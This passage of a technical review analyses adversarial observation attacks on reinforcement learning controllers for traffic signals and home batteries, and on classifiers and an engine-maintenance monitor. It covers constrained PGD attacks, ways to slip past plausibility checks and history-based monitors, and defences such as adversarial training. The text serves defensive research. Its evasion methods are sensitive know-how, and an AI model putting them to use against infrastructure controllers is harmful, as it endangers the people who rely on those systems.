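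An attacker can combine the two approaches when the observation is a list of readings. The model can produce the load and generation readings from the history, and the attacker can then compute net demand from the balance. Sun and colleagues reject existing methods for constrained diffusion because those methods need explicit rules that are easy to evaluate, which nobody has for video frames. Their objection doesn't apply here because the balance between the three readings is such a rule.

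### Temporally coupled perturbations in robust training

A simpler way to link steps is to limit how fast the perturbation can change. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) formally introduced this type of attack in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*. They train the agent and the attacker as opponents in a game where neither has full information, and look for an approximate equilibrium.

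Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, extend the idea to constrained reinforcement learning, where the agent must also keep a safety cost low. Their attacker must satisfy

‖δₜ − δₜ₋₁‖ ≤ cₜ, with cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + α‖δₜ₋₁‖,

where α is between 0 and 1. This limit does not make the altered observations valid. If a true reading can change by r per step, the altered one can change by up to r + cₜ, which breaks the rate limit unless the true reading happens to move more slowly.

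The limit also loosens over time. Suppose each perturbation has a norm of 0.1, the whole budget, and α is 0.1. If the limit starts at 0.02, it grows by 0.01 per step and reaches 0.2 after 18 steps. Two perturbations within the budget cannot differ by more than 0.2, so the coupling has no effect from then on.

To train a robust agent, Xu and colleagues estimate the worst safety cost an attacker could cause. A network learns this estimate from

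Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ · max over a′ in Ω(s′) of Q(s′, a′),

averaged over the possible next states s′. Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost, and Ω(s′) contains every action the attacker could cause by altering s′ within the norm ball. (The printed training loss takes a minimum instead, which would estimate the lowest cost.) This set ignores the coupling between steps, so the estimate can be higher than any coupled attack could achieve. That is safe but may make the agent too cautious. A network that also received the previous perturbation could restrict Ω to actions that a coupled attacker could still cause.

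During training, the method limits how strongly the agent's rewards correlate over time and how abruptly their distribution changes. Xu and colleagues tested it on four simulated robot tasks. The table gives the average safety cost under their coupled attack.

| Training | Ball-Circle | Ball-Run | Car-Circle | Car-Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robust training | 75.4 | 241.5 | 2.7 | 30.8 |
| Against an uncoupled attack that raises cost | 25.3 | 29.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
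| TCRL | 3.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.2 |

TCRL had the lowest cost on all four tasks, but its agents also earned more reward under attack than without it. On Car-Run, the reward rose from 760 to 900 while the cost rose only from 0 to 0.18. The attack was meant to lower the reward and raise the cost, with more weight on the reward. Leaving the observations unchanged would have served that aim better, so part of TCRL's apparent robustness may come from a weak attack.

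## What constraints do to attacks on traffic and energy controllers, and how defences use them

Constraints can only weaken an attack. Two simulation studies of reinforcement learning agents, one controlling a traffic signal and the other a household battery, help show by how much.

### A traffic signal that receives false queue reports

Saleh and colleagues simulated one real junction in Cologne with realistic demand. The victim policy, which they trained with PPO, picks one of eight signal phases every 10 seconds. Without an attack, vehicles waited 5.3 seconds on average under this policy, compared with 38.9 seconds under a fixed-time plan, which ignores the traffic.

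The feasible attack can only add vehicles to two queues on one road. It runs 10 steps of PGD and clips both perturbations to between zero and the budget after each step. The unconstrained attack can raise or lower all 16 entries of the observation. The table gives the results for a budget of ten vehicles per lane.

| Attack | Entries it can change | Average waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 5.3 s |
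| Random inflation | 2, upwards only | 9.8 s |
| PGD with a surrogate's gradients | 2, upwards only | 15.4 s |
| PGD with the victim's gradients | 2, upwards only | 17.0 s |
| Always report the maximum queue | 2, upwards only | 17.5 s |
| Unconstrained PGD with the victim's gradients | 16, both directions | 56.4 s |

The two attacks with the victim's gradients come from a separate set of runs, in which the surrogate attack reached 16.4 seconds.

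Within the feasible set, using the victim's gradients gave the attacker almost no advantage. The attacker chooses two numbers between 0 and 10, and setting both to 10 is usually close to the worst choice for the other roads. A fixed rule can do this without knowledge of the controller, while random inflation usually falls short of those values. When access constraints leave only a few features and one useful direction, an evaluator should therefore test the extreme points before running a gradient attack.

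The false queues work by making the controller give the attacker's road more green time. Under the surrogate attack, that road had a green signal 66% of the time, up from 46%. The average wait on the other three roads rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds, while the wait on the attacker's road fell slightly.

The main victim was more vulnerable than most. Saleh and colleagues trained five more policies in the same way, and the surrogate attack raised their average waiting time to 11.9 seconds, with a range from 10.0 to 13.3. (Their list of limitations still describes the results as coming from a single trained policy.)

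#### What the gap between 17 and 56 seconds measures

Saleh and colleagues conclude that the damage depends on whether an attack is realisable and hardly at all on what the attacker knows about the controller. Their results support the claim about knowledge for attackers who can only inflate two queues. The evidence on realisability is harder to interpret because the two white-box attacks differ in both access and validity.

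The unconstrained attack has wider access, since it reaches all four roads instead of one and changes waiting times as well as queues. It can also produce impossible observations. At this budget it can change a reported waiting time by up to 50 seconds, and Saleh and colleagues describe no step that would stop it from changing a reported queue of 2 vehicles to −8.

A third attack could separate the effects of access and validity. It would have access to all 16 entries but could report only whole-number, non-negative queues with matching waiting times. Comparing it with the feasible attack would measure the effect of access, and comparing it with the unconstrained attack would measure the effect of validity. Without this comparison, validity could account for most of the 39 seconds or almost none of them.

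The feasible attack isn't fully valid either, because it lengthens queues without changing the waiting times. Saleh and colleagues expect that raising the waiting times as well would only strengthen the attack, but they did not test this. A fully valid attack could change more features but would have to keep them consistent, so its damage could be above or below 17.0 seconds.

The attack also doesn't round queue lengths to whole vehicles. At this budget, each step of PGD changes a queue by 1.5 vehicles, so a search that reverses direction at the end can end with 8.5 extra vehicles. Rounding would probably have changed little, since most searches end at the budget limit. The earlier study *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* avoids fractional counts by having each vehicle pretend to be a number of vehicles chosen from a fixed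 set.

Despite these gaps, the choice of attack changes the practical conclusion. Under the unconstrained attack, the learned controller does worse than the fixed-time plan, which suggests that the plan would be the better choice for the junction. Under the feasible attack, the controller still does much better than the plan, even with a budget of 20 vehicles per lane, which raises waiting times to 27–29 seconds.

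### A battery controller under a limited attack

The energy study by Broda-Milian and colleagues tests one validity constraint more cleanly. Their limited attack, the version tuned for stealth, uses PGD with the bifurcation layer, leaves solar generation and the time features unchanged, and keeps every feature between 0 and 1. In physical units, the budget lets the attacker change the outdoor temperature by 0.8 °C, the humidity by 2.7 percentage points, the household load by 0.2 kWh and the battery's charge level by 3 percentage points.

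The range limit reduced the attack's added electricity consumption by more than a third, compared with an attack that could change the same features by the same amounts without the limit. This was a larger reduction than Broda-Milian and colleagues got from fixing solar generation or from shrinking the budget for net consumption.

One likely reason is that some features are often at a limit. Solar irradiance is zero all night, so any decrease during those hours is invalid. The policy never received negative irradiance in training, so its response to such a value may be arbitrary.

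Solar generation needed separate treatment because it never exceeded 0.004 on its supposed scale from 0 to 1, as Broda-Milian reports in his thesis.

The next table shows how much the limited attack raised each measure for three agents. Each increase is a fraction of the value for a building without a learned controller, so 0.10 means 10% of that value.

| Agent | Electricity consumption | Daily peaks | Ramping |
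|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, discrete actions | 0.025 | 0.060 | 0.142 |
| PPO, continuous actions | 0.104 | 0.093 | 0.156 |
| Soft actor-critic, continuous actions | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.123 |

The attack reduced the controllers' benefit but didn't eliminate it. Consumption and daily peaks stayed below those of a building without a learned controller.

Discrete actions seem to protect the agent, but the two PPO agents were also trained differently. The agent with continuous actions needed 80 times as many training episodes and a different reward function to reach a similar level of consumption, so some of the difference in robustness could come from the training.

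#### Detecting the limited attack

Broda-Milian and colleagues tested whether the altered observations looked normal as a group, using the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far apart the distributions of two samples are. For a baseline, they randomly split the hours of each day in a year without attacks into two halves, 100 times. The discrepancy between the altered and original observations was smaller than the discrepancy between the halves in any of the 100 splits.

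They describe this test as the best case for a defender, who would normally have only historical data for comparison. However, the baseline makes the test easier to pass, because the two clean halves contain different hours, while the altered sample contains a slightly changed copy of every original observation. Passing therefore shows only that the attack changed the distribution less than a random split does.

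The same test easily detected the attack when applied to the size of the changes between consecutive observations. The estimated probability that the clean and altered changes had the same distribution was 0%. The attack computes each perturbation separately, so it may raise the temperature by 0.8 °C in one hour and lower it by 0.8 °C in the next. The average hourly change grew by 49% for temperature and 50% for net consumption. Still, 97.6% of the altered changes were within the range of the clean ones, so a defender could detect the attack from a year of data but would struggle with a single hour.

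#### Rules the limited attack still breaks

The attack did not enforce the energy balance between features. Net consumption combines the household load, solar generation and the energy flowing into or out of the battery, but the attack perturbed load, battery charge and net consumption separately. Converted to physical units, the budgets in the thesis let the attacker raise net consumption by about 0.4 kWh and lower the load by 0.2 kWh in the same observation. With solar generation fixed, these two changes alone create a discrepancy of more than 0.6 kWh, in a house whose load varies over a range of about 7 kWh.

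Broda-Milian notes two more inconsistencies. The altered data contain spikes of sunlight at night, because the range limit permits any value from 0 to 1. He suggests setting the budget to zero whenever the true irradiance is zero. Forecasts also become less accurate, since the attack can raise a forecast and later lower the reading it refers to. The extra error can be at most twice the budget. For temperature, it reached 1.6 °C and averaged 0.75 °C.

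### Plausibility checks

A defender can check observations against any rule that an attack breaks and reject those that fail. Saleh and colleagues propose comparing the reports from different roads and limiting how fast a reported queue can grow. They leave both ideas to future work and recommend testing them against an attacker who adapts.

An attacker who knows about a check can treat it as another validity constraint and enforce it with a penalty, a projection or a repair. The check then limits the damage to what the strongest attack that passes it can do. In the battery example, rejecting observations that violate N = L − G makes the smallest successful perturbation only 13% longer.

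A limit on queue growth may achieve even less. Suppose a lane can gain at most five vehicles in 10 seconds, and the true queue is steady. An attacker who suddenly adds ten invented vehicles fails the check, but one who adds five to the first report and ten to every later report passes. The check delays the full attack by only 10 seconds.

A check on the changes between battery observations would be harder to evade, because the present attack changes direction so often. But illusory attacks have evaded learned checks of this kind in other simulated control tasks, although they sometimes did less damage as a result.

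#### A check based on a machine's history

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) measured what an attacker who knows the check can still do. In the system under attack, a neural network uses sensor readings to estimate how many operating cycles an aircraft engine has left before it fails, and a language model then decides whether to request maintenance. This system is not a reinforcement learning agent. The attacker alters the sensor readings to make a healthy engine look worn out or a failing engine look healthy.

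A check that only required the estimate to be in a fixed physical range did not prevent either attack. An estimate of 80 cycles for a failing engine passes the check, because 80 cycles is a normal value for some engines.

The better check uses the history of the individual engine. Remaining life cannot rise, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle of operation. The monitor takes the recent estimates it has accepted, subtracts the cycles run since each one, and computes the median of the results. If the new estimate is too far above or below what this history allows, a person makes the decision instead. Arunkumar and colleagues set the threshold using complete records of clean engines, aiming to send at most 5% of clean cases to a person. In the test, the monitor sent 2.7% of them.

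They then considered a covert attacker who knows the threshold and stays just below it. The share of cases in which this attacker could cause a false alarm on a healthy engine fell from 52.9% to 4.6%, and the share in which they could hide a failing engine fell from 15.1% to zero. By comparison, an attacker who adapted to a statistical detector, which measures how far readings are from the training data, defeated it in 50.4% of cases.

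A persistent attacker did much better, because every altered estimate that the monitor accepts becomes part of the history, and many small changes can shift the reference for later estimates. With a history of five estimates, this attacker could still cause false alarms in 86.8% of cases. A stricter threshold reduced this to 77.5%, but raised the share of clean cases sent to a person from 3.0% to 16.5%. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that only a reference the attacker cannot influence would stop such an attack.

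A battery controller can check its reported charge level against a log of how much it has charged and discharged the battery. Even a false charge level that drifts slowly will eventually be inconsistent with the log. The log can't be used to check outdoor temperature or electricity price, so those readings would need an independent source.

#### What happens after a rejection

A controller also needs a fallback for the observations it rejects. If the controller at the Cologne junction switched to the fixed-time plan, the average wait would rise to 38.9 seconds, more than twice as long as under the feasible ten-vehicle attack. An attacker who knew this could break a rule to trigger the switch. Arunkumar and colleagues treat forced rejections as a second goal of the attacker for the same reason. A milder fallback would replace only the suspicious readings, for example with the last accepted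 ones, but those become less accurate as the attack continues.

### When robustness to a norm ball is enough

A defender can aim for robustness to every perturbation in a norm ball instead of writing down the rules that valid observations follow. A policy that is robust to the whole ball is also robust to the valid observations inside it, whatever the rules are, because shrinking the set of perturbations cannot make the worst one more harmful. This holds for the reward of a whole episode as well as for a single action.

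The implication holds only if the ball contains every observation the attacker can produce and robustness means a bound on the worst case. In the traffic example, an ℓ∞ ball with a radius of 0.05 on the normalised queues covers changes of up to two vehicles, so it offers no guarantee against an attacker who adds ten. Withstanding PGD does not establish a worst-case bound, because PGD may miss a valid perturbation in the ball that defeats the policy.

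A policy that is robust to valid perturbations may not be robust to invalid ones. The battery controller with the extra term −20(L − G − N) is as robust to valid perturbations as the original, but a tiny perturbation that breaks the balance changes its action. A policy that is robust only to valid perturbations therefore needs a working check that rejects invalid ones.

#### What the larger set costs

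Making a controller robust to the whole ball, including invalid inputs, can reduce its clean performance (its performance without an attack). Suppose a traffic signal should keep its phase when 3 cars are waiting and change it when 4 are waiting, and the attack budget is 0.6 of a car. A controller that follows this rule is already robust to every valid perturbation, because no other whole number is within 0.6 of the true count. But an input of 3.5 cars lies in the balls around both 3 and 4, and no policy can both keep and change the phase at that input. To be robust on both balls, the controller must take the same action for 3 cars as for 4, which is a mistake in one of the two cases even without an attack.

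The conflict arises because the balls around two real observations overlap at an invalid point. If that point were valid, a defender who considered only valid perturbations would face the same conflict.

In other cases the larger set costs nothing. Adding ⅔(L − G − N) to the margin of the original battery controller changes no decision on real observations, because the added term is always zero for them. The margin becomes

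m = (4G − L − 5N)/3 − 0.1.

Its gradient now points along the balance, so an attacker gains nothing by violating the balance. The smallest successful perturbation in the whole ball rises from 0.082 to 0.093, the same as for valid perturbations. Training against the whole ball could produce this improvement without using the balance, but it isn't guaranteed to.

### Training on valid perturbations

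In their 2021 study, Simonetto and colleagues tested training classifiers on valid perturbations. They attacked each classifier on its training data, added the successful valid examples to that data with the correct labels, and retrained the classifier. They then attacked the retrained classifier with four times the budget used to create the added examples.

The table gives the success rate of MoEvA2, a genetic algorithm that also created the examples for retraining. A random forest is a classifier that combines many decision trees. The last two columns involve a defence with added constraints, explained below.

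| Data and classifier | No defence | Retraining | Added constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, neural network | 97.48% | 82.00% | 80.43% | 77.43% |
| Botnet, neural network | 100% | 0.8% | 0% | not tested |
| Loans, random forest | 41.51% | 3.90% | 19.73% | 0.77% |
| Botnet, random forest | 5.41% | 4.67% | 6.63% | 4.67% |
| Malware, random forest | 39.30% | 37.69% | 28.52% | 28.98% |
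| Phishing, random forest | 31.89% | 22.14% | 20.99% | 15.94% |

Retraining stopped nearly all attacks on the botnet neural network but few on the malware classifier. The attack ran against the retrained classifiers and used their outputs, so these results already account for an attacker who knows of the defence.

Adversarial training also worked better when the examples came from a stronger attack. When Simonetto and colleagues retrained the loan network on examples from their gradient attack C-PGD, MoEvA2 still succeeded 94.90% of the time. Retraining on the same number of MoEvA2 examples reduced its success rate to 85.20%, and using more of them reduced it to the 82.00% in the table.

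Part of the protection only delayed the attack. MoEvA2 reached a success rate of 84% on the undefended loan network after 12 generations, but needed about 100 to reach the same rate against the defended networks. An evaluator who stopped after 12 generations would have greatly overestimated the defence.

For a policy, an adversary would alter the observations during training, and each altered observation would be projected or repaired to make it valid. The results for classifiers don't show how well this would work. A policy's actions also change which states it reaches, so training would have to cover states that occur only under attack.

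### Training against a learned adversary

Broda-Milian and colleagues trained their discrete battery agent using alternating training with a learned adversary (ATLA). The adversary is a second reinforcement learning agent that receives the true observation, chooses a perturbation, and earns the negative of the battery agent's reward. The two agents take turns, with one learning while the other stays fixed.

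The adversary had a separate budget for each type of feature, based on how much that feature normally changes between two observations. As in the limited attack, it could not alter the time features, but its other budgets were much larger. On a scale from 0 to 1, it could change temperature by 0.16, load by 0.37 and electricity price by 0.52, compared with 0.03 for each in the limited attack. It did not have to preserve the balance between features.

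Broda-Milian reports that training was sensitive to these budgets. With budgets about 1.7 times as large, the agent learned never to charge or discharge the battery, a useless policy that an adversary cannot make any worse. With budgets half as large, the adversary had no noticeable effect on the agent's reward. Longer turns helped, as did starting the agent against an untrained adversary, whose perturbations were close to random. The soft actor-critic agent never learned a useful policy under the same budgets.

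After ATLA, a newly trained adversary had almost no effect on the discrete agent. Broda-Milian and colleagues then tried the gradient attacks, using the retrained policy's parameters, and in all cases the retrained agent lost less performance than the ordinary one. But it also used more electricity without an attack, and this increase cancelled out the benefit for consumption. Its daily peaks and ramping were lower than the ordinary agent's under attack but higher without one. Broda-Milian and colleagues don't recommend ATLA as a general defence for this task, but suggest it could be worthwhile for a large storage facility that affects the grid.

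The share of actions that each attack changed shows what the agent had learned.

| Attack | Ordinary training | ATLA |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with limited perturbations | 39.0% | 44.7% |
| Any change of action | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Forcing the worst action | 100% | 93.4% |

ATLA hardly made the actions harder to change. Instead, the agent had learned a policy for which the changed actions did less harm.

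The first row also shows why the implication for norm balls requires a worst-case bound. The limited attack's perturbations all lie within the ATLA adversary's budgets, which are 5 to 17 times as large for most features, so an agent robust to everything within those budgets would have withstood the attack. The attack succeeded because training protected the agent from the perturbations the adversary had learned to use, and PGD found others.

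Retraining with ATLA also made the agent rely more on the time and less on the battery's charge and the household load. This is sensible if the controller reads the time from its own clock. But if an attacker could alter the time features, this agent might be more vulnerable than an ordinary one. Broda-Milian did not test that case.

The defence worked better against a black-box attack that used a single gradient step on a surrogate trained from recorded observations and actions. Adding the bifurcation layer greatly increased the harm this attack did to the ordinary agent, but the increase was less than half as large for the agent trained with ATLA.

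### Adding constraints as a defence

Simonetto and colleagues also tried to make valid attacks harder by adding rules to the data. They took two important features that an attacker can change and computed their exclusive or (XOR), a new feature that is 1 if exactly one of the two is at or above its average and 0 otherwise. The classifier also receives this new feature, and an altered example is valid only if the feature still matches its definition.

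For the battery controller, suppose the average load is 0.5 and the average generation is 0.45. In the true observation, load (L = 0.6) and generation (G = 0.5) are both above average, so the new feature is 0. The shortest valid attack lowers generation to 0.443, just below its average, so the attacker must also change the new feature to 1. If the average generation were 0.3, the same attack would leave the new feature at 0, and the defence would not make the attack any harder.

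On the loan network, this defence reduced the success rate of C-PGD from 9.85% to zero and that of MoEvA2 from 97.48% to 80.43%. It stopped all attacks on the botnet network. Combining it with retraining helped further on the loan and phishing data. Simonetto and colleagues report that the classifiers performed about as well as before on unaltered data.

They assumed that the attacker knew the added features and rules, but an attacker can use this knowledge in different ways. C-PGD depends on gradients, and XOR has no useful ones. However, a formula defines the new feature, so an attacker can make the added rule hold by recomputing the feature after every change to the original features, as the repair operator of the later constrained adaptive attack does for other formulas. The rule by itself doesn't rule out any valid choice of the original features, because each choice has exactly one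 valid value of the new feature.

The budget may still rule out some attacks. If the ℓ2 norm includes the new feature, changing that feature from 0 to 1 increases the size of the battery attack from 0.093 to about 1.0, which a small budget would exclude. This protection depends on counting the computed feature toward the budget. If the controller computes the feature itself from the altered load and generation, the attacker changes only those readings, and the change in the feature uses none of the budget.

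The defence requires retraining the classifier with the added features, which can also improve robustness by changing how the classifier uses its original inputs. The published results don't separate this effect from that of making the attack's search harder. The 0% result on the botnet network is especially uncertain, because MoEvA2 needed hundreds of generations on those data even without the defence. Running the attack for longer, with the added features recomputed after each change, would show how much of the protection remains.
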